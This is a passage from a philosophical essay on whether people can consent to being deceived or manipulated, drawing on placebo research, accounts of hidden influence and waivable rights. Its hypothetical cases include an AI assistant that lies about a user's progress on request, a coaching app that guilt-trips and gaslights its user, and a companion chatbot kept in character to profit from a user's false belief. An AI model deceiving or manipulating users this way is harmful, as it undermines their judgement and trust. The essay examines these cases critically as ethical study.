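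In disjunctive informing, researchers list the possibilities without saying which is real, as in "this could be either an active medication or a placebo". Participants can then consider whether they would accept each possibility. The researchers don't have to lie, but they can still deceive people. In *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, participants mostly believed that they were in a randomized trial, and nobody told them directly whether they were getting the treatment. The experimenters used repeated experience of the supposed treatment to convince them that it was relieving their pain. According to the paper, this avoids some of the ethical problems of open verbal deception, but the experimenters still intended people to believe something false. Justman (2013), in *Deceit and transparency in Placebo Research*, complains that placebo experiments rely on crafty ambiguities and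 half-truths as well as on outright lies.

Um's other remedy is domain specification, or saying what the deception will be about. A poker player can agree to be misled about the cards others hold without agreeing to be misled about whether they have an extra one up their sleeve. Chloe has already specified a domain by limiting the lies to her progress. Domain specification is harder for researchers who use the balanced placebo design, because saying that the deception concerns the contents of the pill reveals most of it.

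### Does a warning spoil the results?

Many researchers worry that people who expect deception will spend the experiment looking for it. Wendler replies that psychology students already do, since they know that psychologists often deceive them. He adds that a warning lets researchers ask for participants' cooperation and promise to reveal everything later, which may make people less inclined to look for the deception. If a warning put off many volunteers, he would take that as evidence that people object to deception and as a further reason to warn them.

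Miller and colleagues describe two early experiments in which warning participants about deception did not change the results. In the 1970s, Holmes and Bennett told psychology students to expect painful electric shocks, which never came. Students who had first heard that experimenters occasionally use deception were just as anxious as the rest, and their pulse and breathing were no different. In the 1980s, Wiener and Erker had 68 students read transcripts of a rape trial and told some of them the wrong verdict. Half had signed a form warning that the researchers might purposely misinform them, but the warning did not affect how they assigned responsibility. Neither experiment is very reassuring, because psychology students without a warning may have suspected deception anyway. Holmes and Bennett also told students only that deception happens in a few experiments.

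Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested the form that Miller and colleagues had written. They recruited 40 people, mainly students, at a Canadian university to try Alevocaine, a supposed painkilling cream that was really moisturizer. For a random half, the consent form ended with the warning, and the experimenter also went over it aloud.

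The experimenter first applied heat to each person's forearm to find the temperatures they rated 3 and 6 out of 10 for pain. The experimenter then put Alevocaine on one patch of skin and a "control cream", the same moisturizer, on another. In the first trials, the experimenter secretly used the milder heat on the Alevocaine patch, so the cream seemed to work. In the final test, both patches got the stronger heat, and any remaining difference in the ratings was a placebo effect. This effect averaged 1.40 points for people without the warning and 1.05 points for people with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Nine of the 20 people with the warning wondered whether Alevocaine was a real drug, compared with seven of the 20 without it.

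The warned group still showed a placebo effect, so the warning clearly didn't abolish it. However, the experiment had too few people to rule out that the warning weakened the effect considerably. The averages and standard deviations that Martin and Katz report imply a 95% confidence interval running from a placebo effect 1.6 points smaller with the warning to one 0.9 points larger.

Gogtay, Kuyare and colleagues (2020), in *A randomized, controlled, equivalence study of authorized versus non-authorized deception*, ran a larger test in Mumbai and analyzed results from 217 patients. All had a wisdom tooth surgically removed and then took the same painkiller, which the researchers randomly labelled "expensive" for some and "inexpensive" for others. About half the patients had signed a form saying "you will be deceived in some way".

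Patients with and without the warning reported similar pain over the next day, with medians of 2 and 3 out of 10. Gogtay and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of consent are equivalent, but their study is a poor test of this because the label made no difference to the pain of patients who hadn't been warned. There was therefore no effect that a warning could have reduced.

The label did seem to matter for one other measure, which was whether patients took an extra painkiller.

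| | "Inexpensive" label | "Expensive" label |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 17 of 56 (30%) | 7 of 56 (13%) |
| No warning | 15 of 50 (30%) | 19 of 55 (35%) |

Gogtay and colleagues suggest that patients who expected deception didn't trust the inexpensive pill and so felt more pain. But these patients took extra painkillers no more often than patients without the warning. The unusual group had both the warning and the "expensive" label, and the researchers say they are unsure why so few of these patients needed more medication. This may be due to chance. The reported counts give a p-value of about 0.04 or 0.06 for the difference between the label's effects with and without the warning, depending on whether one compares odds or percentages. If the difference is real, the warning made people respond more strongly to the false label, perhaps by drawing their attention to it.

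### How people feel about having been deceived

The warnings deterred hardly anyone. Nobody declined to take part in Martin and Katz's experiment after reading the consent form, and the only person who refused consent in Mumbai had a form without the warning. When Martin and Katz asked people how they felt when they read the warning, 90% said they had felt curious and intrigued, 30% anxious and 5% angry.

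After the debriefing, 19 of the 20 people who had received the warning approved of it, and seven of them said they would have felt angry, disappointed or cheated without it. But of the 20 people who had gone without it, 17 didn't wish they'd had it, and none reported such feelings. People may approve of whichever procedure they got. Martin and Katz also suspect that some participants hid their annoyance from the experimenter who had just deceived them.

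The Mumbai patients more clearly preferred to be warned. Of those who were warned, 84% were glad to have known, and 63% of those who weren't would have liked to know. But the warning didn't noticeably reduce bad feeling. When Gogtay and colleagues asked patients whether they felt hurt, cheated or taken for granted, 78% of those who were warned said no, compared with 81% of those who weren't.

This is a problem for Wendler, who hoped that people who mind deception would read the warning and stay away. If a fifth of the patients minded and almost nobody refused, those who minded either didn't foresee how they would feel or didn't feel able to say no. Gogtay and colleagues note that patients in India often leave decisions to their doctors and trust them completely. Miller and colleagues worry about this kind of trust too. They criticize an experiment on irritable bowel syndrome in which the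 patients' usual doctor deceived them, and say someone else could have done it.

How much people mind a deception also depends on how it turns out. *Placebo acceptability in chronic pain patients* asked patients to rate placebo treatment from 0 (not deceptive) to 10 (completely deceptive). When the doctor hid the placebo and the patient improved, the median rating was 5. It rose to 9 if the patient stayed the same and 10 if the patient got worse. Ratings for an openly given placebo were lower but followed the same pattern, at 3, 4 and 6. If Chloe reacts similarly, she may mind her assistant's lies much more if her project fails than if it succeeds.

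Debriefing can also do harm. Someone who got better on a placebo may be embarrassed to find out, and the improvement may fade once they know. *Reactions to treatment debriefing among the participants of a placebo controlled trial* therefore recommends asking people when they enrol whether they will want to know which treatment they had. Chloe could likewise decide at the start whether the assistant should give her a list of its false reports when the project ends. But if she plans to use the reports afterwards, for example to estimate how long her next project will take, she will need the list.

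## The view that open influence needs no permission

Chloe can't tell which of her assistant's reports are lies, and Dev doesn't know what the researchers are hiding, so both have to consent to something they won't recognize when it happens. But Ana knows that the language model is giving her one side of the argument, and Ben knows that his coaching app is trying to get him out of the house. On the third view, manipulation is wrong because it is hidden, so Ana and Ben don't need to consent to influence they can see.

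### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, when they aren't aware of how the influence works and couldn't easily find out.

The weakness may just be a lack of information. In one example, someone who wants the house cleaned lies to his partner that her mother is coming to visit. Instead of lying, he could quietly play on her guilt, or mention how tidy the neighbours are to exploit her wish to be like other people. On this account, he manipulates her in all three cases, as long as she doesn't realise what he is doing.

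Whether influence is hidden matters so much because people are always under some influence and can usually notice it and allow for it. Once the partner realizes that he is trying to make her feel guilty, she can take that into account. She may still clean the house, but she will know why. If she doesn't realize, she acts for reasons she can't recognize, and perhaps for purposes she would reject. Susser and colleagues say that people who later discover they were influenced this way feel "played".

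This explains why Ana's request seems harmless without having to show that her consent was valid, so nobody has to ask how much she understood or exactly what her permission covered. Her request matters only because it lets her know what the model is doing. She would have known the same thing if the model had announced that it would argue one side.

On this view, Ben's app would not need his permission to openly shame him for skipping a run, because he knows what it is doing and why. But it would need his permission to send a false message that his friends have all been out running, because the message works only if he doesn't see through it. Chloe's assistant and Dev's researchers need permission for the same reason.

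Susser and colleagues don't claim that all open influence is acceptable. They point out that coercion is usually open too, and it is almost always wrong. The third view therefore needs a further premise, that open influence wrongs no one who is free to refuse it. This is doubtful. Suppose an app that Ben had never asked for help announced that it would shame him about his body until he took up running. He would know exactly what it was doing and could ignore it, but he could still reasonably object. His own app can do the same only because he asked it to, so his request seems to give permission as well as information. A defender of the view might say that the uninvited app is cruel rather than manipulative. That may be right, but Ben would still have an objection to cruel treatment that he could waive.

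### When agreement removes the deception

The third view is more convincing about fiction and role-play. Agreement can permit an act that is still deceptive, as Chloe's does, or it can change the situation so that the act no longer deceives anyone.

Suppose Farah has a job interview next week and asks a chatbot to play the interviewer, a Mrs Lindqvist who has run the department for twelve years. Everything Mrs Lindqvist says about her career is false, but Farah doesn't believe any of it, and nobody is trying to make her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely accepted definition of lying requires that the speaker intend someone to believe what he says. So the chatbot isn't lying and doesn't need permission to lie. The sixteenth-century writer Philip Sidney defended poets similarly, saying that a poet never lies because he affirms nothing.

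One way to tell the two kinds of agreement apart is by whether they can continue after an honest answer. If Farah interrupts the interview to ask whether Mrs Lindqvist exists, the chatbot can say no and then carry on, but if Chloe asks whether Thursday's report was true, an honest answer would end the deception.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has a more general account of when people may say false things. She holds that a speaker lies by intentionally presenting something as true without believing it, even with no intent to deceive, because listeners need to be able to rely on what people say about their own beliefs. She allows exceptions in what she calls justified suspended contexts, which have "a normatively justified reason for the suspension of the presumption of truthfulness" (quoted in Simpson's 2015 review of her book *Speech Matters*).

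In *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, Shiffrin (2019) gives the example of hospitality. When people welcome a guest or respond to someone who has just shared their work, they speak at first to put a vulnerable person at ease, and nobody should treat what they say as a detailed report of what they think. Her account extends naturally to Farah's interview, where the false statements serve a purpose that both sides understand.

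However, suspending the presumption of truthfulness doesn't always prevent deception. Shiffrin, like Korsgaard, discusses the murderer at the door. She thinks you may tell him something false, because telling him the truth would make you complicit in the crime. He may well believe you, and then you have deceived him. Dev's study is similar, since the researchers need him to believe something false even though they have warned him. Simpson reports that Shiffrin is reluctant to treat psychology experiments as suspended contexts, because she thinks this would weaken a university's visible commitment to knowledge. The third view covers only settings in which both sides know that the presumption is suspended.

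Suspension is also limited by topic. According to Simpson, Shiffrin would let you misstate the victim's whereabouts but not pretend to be the murderer's ally while secretly working against him. Farah's role-play has a limit too. Mrs Lindqvist's career is fictional, but if she says that candidates must by law disclose their previous salary, Farah may take this as a fact about the real world, because she is there to learn about interviews. If the claim is false, the role-play does not excuse the chatbot for misleading her.

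### When the user loses track

Farah's interview lasts half an hour. When a chatbot plays a human companion every night for a year, it is harder for the user to keep in mind that the companion is fictional. Greg has set up a character called Nina, and he would tell anyone who asked him at lunch that she is software. But he may not be thinking about that at one in the morning, when Nina says she has had a terrible day.

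People cry at films without trying to help the characters, so feeling sorry for Nina doesn't show that he has forgotten she is fictional. But if he cancels dinner with a friend because Nina will be lonely, he is relying on the story as if it were true. His agreement then no longer prevents deception, because it did so only while he knew the story was made up.

Shiffrin says that people who are unsure whether a conversation has moved from kindness to frankness can settle it by asking, directly or indirectly, what the conversation is for. A cook whose guests praise her soup can tell them that she is thinking of selling it and wants their real opinion. This is harder for Greg, because if he asks Nina whether she is real, both his question and her answer that she is could be part of the story. He needs a way to step outside the fiction, such as a word that always makes the chatbot drop the role.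 Such a way out would be useful even if the law already required the provider to tell him that he was talking to an AI, because he knew that when he started.

It may not be anyone's fault at first that Greg loses track of the fiction. Shiffrin notes that a listener can form a false belief through his own mistake, and that it can be hard to say whether the speaker should have prevented it. But if the company can see from his messages that he has started to believe Nina is real, and keeps her in character because users like him rarely cancel, it is making money from his false belief. His original request does little to justify this, because he asked for a story and no longer treats it as one.

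### Influence that people can see

Losing track is a practical problem for the third view, but its defenders can reply that the influence on Greg is no longer open. A more basic objection is that an influence can bypass people's reasoning even when they see it clearly.

One of Cohen's examples of this is the mother who reproaches her daughter with the hardships of raising her. In another, which he takes from Anne Barnhill, a couple are discussing whether to go camping, and the parent who wants to go calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer. The other parent knows exactly what has happened, but would now rather go than disappoint them. In a third, Dan feels too lazy to do a maths problem, so he tells John that he finds it a bit too hard but that John will surely solve it quickly. John knows that he himself is vain about his ability, and solves the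 problem anyway.

Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the strategy and failed. They would call someone manipulative if he often attempts this, but say that he succeeds in manipulating only when the target is unaware. Dan could have tried to hide his strategy. This is less plausible for the parent in the camping trip case, who makes the appeal in front of the person it is aimed at and doesn't seem to be hiding anything.

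Another reply is that an open influence people can't resist is coercion. Cohen thinks this would count too many influences as coercion. If open seduction were coercion, an unfaithful husband could escape blame by proving that someone had openly seduced him. Drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives to charm doctors, and it would be absurd to say that a doctor who enjoys the attention and prescribes the drug was coerced. Cohen adds that people normally have more control over influences they can see. So if open guilt trips were coercive, hidden ones would be even more so, and very little would still count as manipulation rather than coercion.

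A defender could say instead that John has acted for a bad reason. But John might deny that Dan's flattery gave him any reason. It made him want to do the problem, and he still wanted to after seeing through it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, similarly argue that people can feel guilt and act on it while fully aware that someone is manipulating them. They also point out that people complain about obviously manipulative advertisements. If manipulation were hidden by definition, this complaint would be a conceptual mistake, but it doesn't seem to be one.

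Fear works in a similar way, although it isn't always irrational. Suppose Ben's app shows him a photograph of a blocked artery whenever he skips a run. If his doctor has warned him about his heart, some fear is appropriate, and the picture may help him take the warning seriously. If he is 25 and healthy, the picture may frighten him far more than his risk justifies. He can know this and still be frightened, just as people can know the accident statistics and still fear flying. The app is equally open in both cases, so openness can't explain why the second seems worse.

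### Nudges and biases

The same question comes up about nudges, which steer people by changing how choices are presented, without removing options or significantly changing what they cost. Many nudges rely on well-known biases, and philosophers disagree about whether this makes them manipulative. Susser and colleagues judge a nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. Nutrition labels are not manipulative by these criteria, because they are visible and help people make informed decisions. They consider putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly manipulative, but think its benefits could justify it.

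Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, thinks that many definitions of nudges prejudge the issue by saying that nudges exploit biases or deficiencies. He describes them more neutrally, as features of a situation that let people use a heuristic, such as leaving things as they are if you don't know enough to make an informed choice.

Suppose Ben's app comes with a beginner's training plan already selected. The setting is a nudge because it gives him the chance to follow the rule of keeping a default when he doesn't know enough to choose for himself. It nudges him if he decides that he doesn't know enough about training, and his action is nudged if he keeps the plan for that reason. He hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. Parmer argues that many such rules are good, and that people can drop them when they see a better way to decide. If Ben has a bad knee, for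 example, he can pick another plan. So a nudge isn't wrong merely because it works through a mental shortcut.

Parmer worries that designers can use people's good reasoning to lead them where the designers want. The app might also have automatic renewal selected by default. Ben may keep this setting by the same sensible rule, but now the rule serves the company. Telling him that the app uses default settings would make both nudges equally open. But he asked for help with exercise, not with staying subscribed, which suggests that his request matters for its purpose as well as for what it lets him know.

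### Knowing in general and knowing at the time

Defenders of the third view can still say that people who know about an influence are able to resist it, even if they sometimes don't. Experiments can test whether disclosure weakens an influence in practice, but it also matters what kind of knowledge people have and when they have it.

A company may publish facts that its users never learn. Jongepier and Klenk mention the language app Duolingo, which said on its own forums that it made money by selling businesses the translations its learners produced for free. A learner who never read the forums could easily have missed this. Jongepier and Klenk use the term factive transparency for cases where the user does know, and would say so if asked. Even then, a runner trying to break her personal record may know that her smartwatch is steering her but be too absorbed to think about it, which they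 call engaged opacity.

Suppose Ben installs an app with a notice that it "uses persuasive techniques". Three weeks later, it sends him a message that his 19-day streak will end at midnight. He isn't thinking about the notice. Susser and colleagues describe hidden influence in two slightly different ways. In one place, they say an influence is hidden if the target isn't conscious of the influencer's strategy "while they are deploying it", which would make the streak message hidden. By their fuller definition, it isn't hidden, because Ben could easily work out how the message was influencing him if he stopped to think.

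The fuller definition seems better here, since otherwise any influence would count as manipulation whenever its target was distracted. But the general notice still isn't enough. Suppose the app sends the message at nine because it has inferred from Ben's phone use that he is lonely then and will do almost anything for praise. He could think about the message all evening without discovering this. He knows that the app is influencing him but not how, so the influence is still hidden under either definition. To make it open, the app would have to tell him what it had inferred and how it was using that.

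Telling Ben about the influence as it happens would help more than telling him weeks before. Jongepier and Klenk mention proposals for apps to deliberately interrupt people so that they can consider whether to continue. They also note that users often can't change how a service influences them and must either accept it or stop using the service. Ben may know all about the nine o'clock message, but he can't do much with this knowledge if he can only stop the message by deleting the app.

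Even a well-timed warning may make no difference. In the introduction to *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk admit that one of them has installed screen-time warnings and happily clicks "Ignore warning for today" to keep scrolling. It is hard to say what this proves, because the editor may have considered the warning and decided that another half hour was worth it, or may have clicked without thinking.

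Ben could respond to the nine o'clock message in either way. If he thinks about it and agrees that he ought to run, he has no complaint. If he runs because he can't shake the shame, which he knows is silly, he is in much the same position as the daughter with the reproachful mother, except that he asked for the message.

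## The view that the right against manipulation can be waived only within limits

Unlike the daughter, who never asked her mother for the reproaches, Ben asked his app for the nine o'clock message. On the fourth view, this matters because people have a right against manipulation, and Ben has waived his. But he can waive it only within limits, so "whatever works" doesn't permit every method that would work.

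### Whether there is such a right

In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) thinks we should now recognize a moral right against manipulation, some of which he regards as a form of theft. He is more cautious about a legal right, because a general law against manipulation could easily be too vague or forbid too much. He would start by banning the worst practices.

The moral right against manipulation would be what philosophers call a claim-right, which Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, contrasts with a mere liberty. If Ben had only a liberty to resist manipulation, he would do nothing wrong by ignoring the app's guilt trips, but the app would do nothing wrong by sending them either. A claim-right gives the app a duty not to send them unless he releases it from that duty.

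*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for such a duty. Manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy, and it replaces their choices with those of outsiders, who usually know less about their lives. Ben's request weakens both objections, especially the second. He knows better than anyone that good arguments have never got him out of the house, so it would be odd to overrule him on the ground that people usually know their own lives best.

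Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, denies that there is a separate right against manipulation. She thinks manipulators act wrongly only when they infringe some other right against interference. In one of her examples, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that this is ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory to explain why people have a right against being misled but not one against being manipulated.

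This disagreement matters less to Ben than one might expect, because on either view we have to ask whether each message infringes some other right, such as his right to privacy. If Gibert is right, Ben has no general right against manipulation to waive. If Parmer is right, Ben can waive that right in one sentence, but he keeps his other rights.

### Waiving a right and giving it up

People have no choice about whether to use some of their rights. Children, for example, have a right to education but have to go to school. Feinberg calls such rights mandatory, and he thinks they are reasonable for children but demeaning for adults. If the right against manipulation were mandatory, Ben would have a duty not to let the app manipulate him. Adults' rights are more often discretionary, so Feinberg's right to go to Boston is also a right to go to Chicago instead, or to stay at home.

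Feinberg also says that people have long confused different ways of losing a right. To forfeit a right is to lose it through one's own fault, as a criminal may lose his right to liberty. To alienate a right is to give it away voluntarily, by either waiving it or relinquishing it. Someone who stays at home this weekend waives her right to go to Boston, but she can still go next weekend. If she relinquished the right, she would need somebody's permission to go. So a right can be inalienable, in the sense that nobody can relinquish it, even though its owner can waive it whenever she likes.

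On the fourth view, Ben can waive his right against manipulation but can't relinquish it. If he waives it, the app may send him guilt trips until he tells it to stop. If he relinquished it, the app could keep sending them even after he told it to stop.

### The case for waiving it completely

*Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes someone with a disabling illness who chooses an experimental operation that might cure her completely or kill her. The surgeon seems to do nothing wrong by operating. People also choose to get drunk, climb dangerous mountains and undergo hypnosis. If an adult can consent to surgery that might kill her, it seems strange that she can't consent to an app manipulating her through her vanity.

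These examples rest on an idea that Feinberg calls personal sovereignty. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes him on a person who rashly endangers his own life. Feinberg says that the person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", so the person must decide what to do with it, as long as other people's interests aren't directly involved.

Some objections to manipulation also lose their force when the person has asked for it. Massimo Renzo, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that even a well-meaning manipulator imposes an end on his target, because he doesn't leave her free to choose whether and how to pursue her own goals. This is a good objection to an app that tricks strangers into exercising, but Ben chose the goal himself and chose to leave the method to the app. Sarah Buss goes further and denies that an autonomous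 person would reject manipulation in general. She points out that much of it is harmless or even valuable, and that falling in love may require some.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, thinks that consent doesn't entirely remove the wrong. He holds that an injustice explains all manipulated behaviour, so he must find one even when experimenters manipulate a consenting volunteer, though he says it may be trivial and the experiment permissible overall. For Klenk, the injustice lies in not caring whether one's method shows people reasons. But Ben has had plenty of reasons and has told the app he doesn't need more. It is hard to see what injustice remains if the app takes him at his word.

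### The case for limits

The argument for limits starts from the premise that Ben's permission counts because he can weigh the reasons for and against the arrangement and change his mind later. If a six-year-old told the app to use whatever worked, she would be permitting very little.

Some manipulation damages these abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, among other tactics, making someone doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's advice, which is usually called gaslighting. Suppose Ben's app spends several months convincing him that he can't tell when he is tired or injured and should trust the app instead. He may have agreed to this at the start, but when he has to decide whether to carry on, he will ask the app. The app has then destroyed the judgement that gave his permission its authority, and he can no longer meaningfully withdraw it.

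In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill used similar reasoning to argue that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery. We normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty. But a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty, so respect for liberty is no reason to enforce the sale. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that someone "should be free not to be free".

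A defender of personal sovereignty can reply that a patient who dies on the operating table can't change her mind either. Feinberg defends people's right to choose death, which is irrevocable. So consent can't always be invalid when it ends the person's power to revoke it.

The difference seems to be that nobody controls the patient after she dies. A slave goes on living and working at someone else's direction, with no say in it. If the gaslighting works, Ben also goes on making decisions, but he makes them as the app directs. So it is more accurate to say that people can't permit others to go on controlling their lives after they have lost the ability to object. (Self-binding agreements, in which people ask others to ignore their later objections, come closer to this limit.)

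Under this limit, people can still consent to almost all ordinary manipulation. The encyclopedia distinguishes everyday tactics from what it calls global manipulation, which reprograms most of a person's beliefs and desires. Mill's argument applies to global manipulation, but a guilt trip leaves Ben still able to think about the app and delete it. Mill himself said that life continually requires people to accept limits on their freedom. The difficult cases are in between, where no single message does much harm but a year of them leaves Ben unable to trust himself.

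A company could avoid some of these problems by dropping a clause. If Ben's contract says that he can never withdraw, we can ignore that clause and treat the rest as an ordinary waiver. This doesn't help with gaslighting, because he would lack the confidence to use his right to withdraw.

### Hypnosis and anaesthesia

Anaesthesia is an obvious challenge to the argument for limits, since patients agree to lose the ability to weigh reasons altogether. Hypnosis is a less dramatic example, though according to the encyclopedia, popular accounts of its power to bypass reason are almost certainly wildly exaggerated. If it did work as it does in films, and Hugo asked a hypnotherapist to make cigarettes taste disgusting to him, he would stop smoking without weighing any reasons, and this still seems fine.

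One explanation is that Hugo loses his judgement only for an hour. The effects may be permanent, as they are when a patient has her appendix removed, but he can think about them afterwards with a clear head. If he decides he misses smoking, he can ask for help in reversing the treatment. Ben's app pressures him every day, so he may never get a similar chance to reflect. Its designers could give him one by stopping all the pressure for a week every few months and then asking him plainly whether he wants to continue.

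Whether someone can recover from manipulation matters even more than how long it lasts. An hour-long session that left Hugo permanently unable to question the hypnotherapist would be very like slavery. A patient can agree to have a brain tumour removed even if the operation will probably impair her judgement for good, but she has an excellent reason to accept the damage, and the surgeon doesn't take over her decisions afterwards. A fitness app could hardly offer anyone as good a reason.

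The permission also has to be narrow, because Hugo can't supervise the hypnotherapist while in a trance. He has agreed to a suggestion about cigarettes, not to a further suggestion that he book ten more sessions. A nineteenth-century judge said about consent to an examination that "the act consented to is not the act done". *Conditional Consent* (Chadha, 2021) discusses such a case, in which a doctor has permission to examine a patient with a medical instrument and sexually assaults her instead.

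Finally, Hugo chose the purpose. It needn't be medical, since people also volunteer for stage hypnosis for fun. But other people may not use his suggestible state for their own purposes. Similarly, a woman who gets drunk at a party has accepted that she may say something silly, but if another guest persuades her to sell him her car for almost nothing, he can't defend himself by saying that she agreed to drink.

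### Games and work

People seem to accept a lot of manipulation in games and business. In one of Gibert's examples, a basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe so that he'll take risks and play badly. In another, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters so that the sweaters will seem cheap by comparison. Gibert thinks these people make their targets reason worse without wronging them at all, and concludes that making someone reason worse can't be wrong in itself.

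Parmer replies that manipulation can still be wrong by default, and he distinguishes two ways an act that is wrong by default can be permissible. Sometimes other considerations outweigh the wrong. Feinberg describes a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin during a blizzard, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. She is justified, but she owes the owner compensation, which suggests that she infringed his rights. In other cases the wrong never arises. A boxer who knocks out his opponent owes him nothing, because the opponent gave up his claim not to be hit by agreeing to fight. Parmer thinks manipulation in games is permissible in the same way as the boxer's punch, and that manipulation is still wrong by default, just as knocking people out is.

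Gibert anticipated this reply. She says that if negotiators waived their right against manipulation, any manipulation of them would be legitimate. But a negotiator may flatter another and still shouldn't bring up sensitive facts about his past to shame him into negotiating badly. So the waiver would have to cover exactly those tactics that don't infringe any other right, which Gibert finds mysterious.

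Parmer answers that waivers always work like this. If I let you into my house, I can't complain that you are trespassing, but I can complain if you break down the door. Similarly, the shamed negotiator can't complain of manipulation, but he can complain that his opponent violated his privacy. This seems right, although Parmer admits that someone still has to explain why taking part in a particular activity waives one right and not another. He also points out that people disagree about what games and jobs permit. American football penalizes unsportsmanlike conduct, for example, and judges can exclude evidence that is likely to mislead a jury.

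Gibert's account is less convincing about people who didn't choose to take part. One of his examples is a lawyer who picks a charming family man as an expert witness to win over the jury. The lawyers on both sides know and have accepted the conventions, but the jurors are there because the court summoned them. If the tactic is permissible, that is probably because the legal system benefits from letting both sides compete, not because the jurors have waived their right against manipulation.

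Ben's case is closer to boxing. Irving should have tried an honest method with Tonya first, but if Ben's request means that no wrong arises, his app can go straight to the guilt trip and owes him no apology afterwards. Unlike a boxing match, though, Ben's arrangement has no rulebook or referee, so its limits depend almost entirely on what he said.

### When manipulation produces the permission

A company could also manipulate Ben into giving his permission. Suppose it falsely tells him on the sign-up page that guilt trips have doubled how much people like him exercise. Mandava and Millum would count his consent as invalid, so the company would not have permission to send him guilt trips.

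Peer pressure, by contrast, does not necessarily invalidate consent. In a vaccine trial in the Gambia, some mothers said they had enrolled their children because they felt pressure when they saw other mothers join. Mandava and Millum imagine researchers exploiting this by choosing enthusiastic mothers to speak first at an information session. This would disrespect the other mothers, but they would still understand the trial and be able to refuse. An app that fills its sign-up page with cheering new members does much the same thing.

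Mandava and Millum also call it circumstantial manipulation when someone wrongfully changes another person's situation so that the desired choice becomes the most reasonable one. For example, Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant and deliberately leaves his wallet at home. John hates to see a bill go unpaid, so he pays for both of them. Peter has treated John badly but hasn't robbed him, because John knows what he is paying for and could pay for only his own meal and leave. Similarly, the fitness company might offer Ben a free assessment and, after he finishes it, reveal that he can see the results only if he accepts coaching by whatever works. Ben's acceptance could be valid because he would understand the offer and could refuse it.

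A company that gets valid consent in these ways still does something wrong. Mandava and Millum think such manipulation is justified only if it achieves something sufficiently valuable and there is no better way to achieve it. A fitness company can describe its methods and ask for consent, so its manipulation would rarely be justified.

These are mostly single decisions, and John's dinner is over once he has paid. Ben's permission continues, and the app could use it to discourage him from withdrawing it, for example by making him feel guilty every time he opens the cancellation page. By Mandava and Millum's test, he might still be consenting each day, because guilt doesn't remove the reasonable alternative of cancelling. This seems too lenient. If his permission has authority partly because he can withdraw it, the app shouldn't manipulate his decision about whether to do so.

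### What Ben's words cover

Ben can't give permission for some of the tactics that might work on him. Chadha imagines Penelope, who tells a friend that he may borrow her car and use her pen, not realizing that the pen belongs to Rex. She can give permission only for the car. Similarly, suppose the app falsely tells Ben's sister that he has a heart problem, so that she will nag him to exercise. Ben can waive only his own rights, and his sister has a right not to be misled.

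Other tactics depend on how much he meant, and he was probably thinking of nagging and guilt, not of lies.

| Tactic | Does "whatever works" cover it? |
|---|---|
| Praising a short run extravagantly | Yes |
| Making him feel guilty about a skipped run | Yes |
| Shaming him about his body | Only if he specifically agrees |
| Exaggerating the danger to his heart | Only if he specifically agrees |
| Falsely saying that his friends have been out running | Only if he specifically agrees |
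| Making him feel guilty about cancelling his subscription | No, because he asked for help with exercise |
| Misleading his sister so that she nags him | No, and he couldn't permit it |
| Teaching him to distrust his own judgement | No, and he couldn't permit it |

Even if Ben agrees to a specific deception, it must leave him free to make his other decisions. If he lets the app exaggerate the danger to his heart, he may get a few frightening messages and go for a run. But if he believes them and starts taking medicine he doesn't need, the deception is affecting decisions well beyond exercise, which his agreement doesn't cover.

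Ben could also attach conditions, and it would matter how the app interpreted them. Chadha points out that a condition can limit what someone permits or determine whether she permits anything at all. Suppose Ben says that the app may use whatever works, provided it doesn't tell his employer how often he runs. If it tells his employer anyway, it has gone beyond his permission. But he may also have meant that the whole arrangement depended on his privacy, in which case the app no longer has permission even for the guilt trips.

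The app could show him the tactics it might use and ask which ones he accepts. He would probably refuse one or two, and his answers would make it much clearer what he was permitting.

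## Does influence still work when people know about it?

If Ben reads a list of his app's tactics and ticks the ones he accepts, some may stop working on him. A company could give this as a reason to keep its methods secret, and Chloe could give it as a reason to ask for lies. Both reasons are much weaker if influence still works on people who know about it. The best evidence comes from open-label placebos, which are inert treatments that doctors or researchers openly describe as inert to the people taking them.

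### The irritable bowel trial

In *Placebos without Deception*, Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010) tested the widespread belief among doctors that placebos work only on people who don't know what they are taking. Their 80 patients had irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic condition that causes abdominal pain and disturbed bowel habits.

Before assigning patients to groups, a doctor or nurse told each of them that the pills were inactive, like sugar pills, and contained no medication. The doctor or nurse then spent about 15 minutes explaining four points: the placebo effect is powerful; the body can respond to placebo pills automatically, as Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell; a positive attitude helps but isn't necessary; and taking the pills faithfully is critical.

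The researchers then gave 37 randomly chosen patients a bottle labelled "placebo pills", with instructions to take two pills twice a day for three weeks. The other 43 got no pills but saw the same staff for about as long. The second group is needed for comparison because many people with irritable bowel syndrome get better for a while without treatment, and sympathetic attention may help too.

| After three weeks | Placebo pills | No pills |
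|---|---|---|
| Average rating of change (4 = no change, 7 = substantially improved) | 5.0 | 3.9 |
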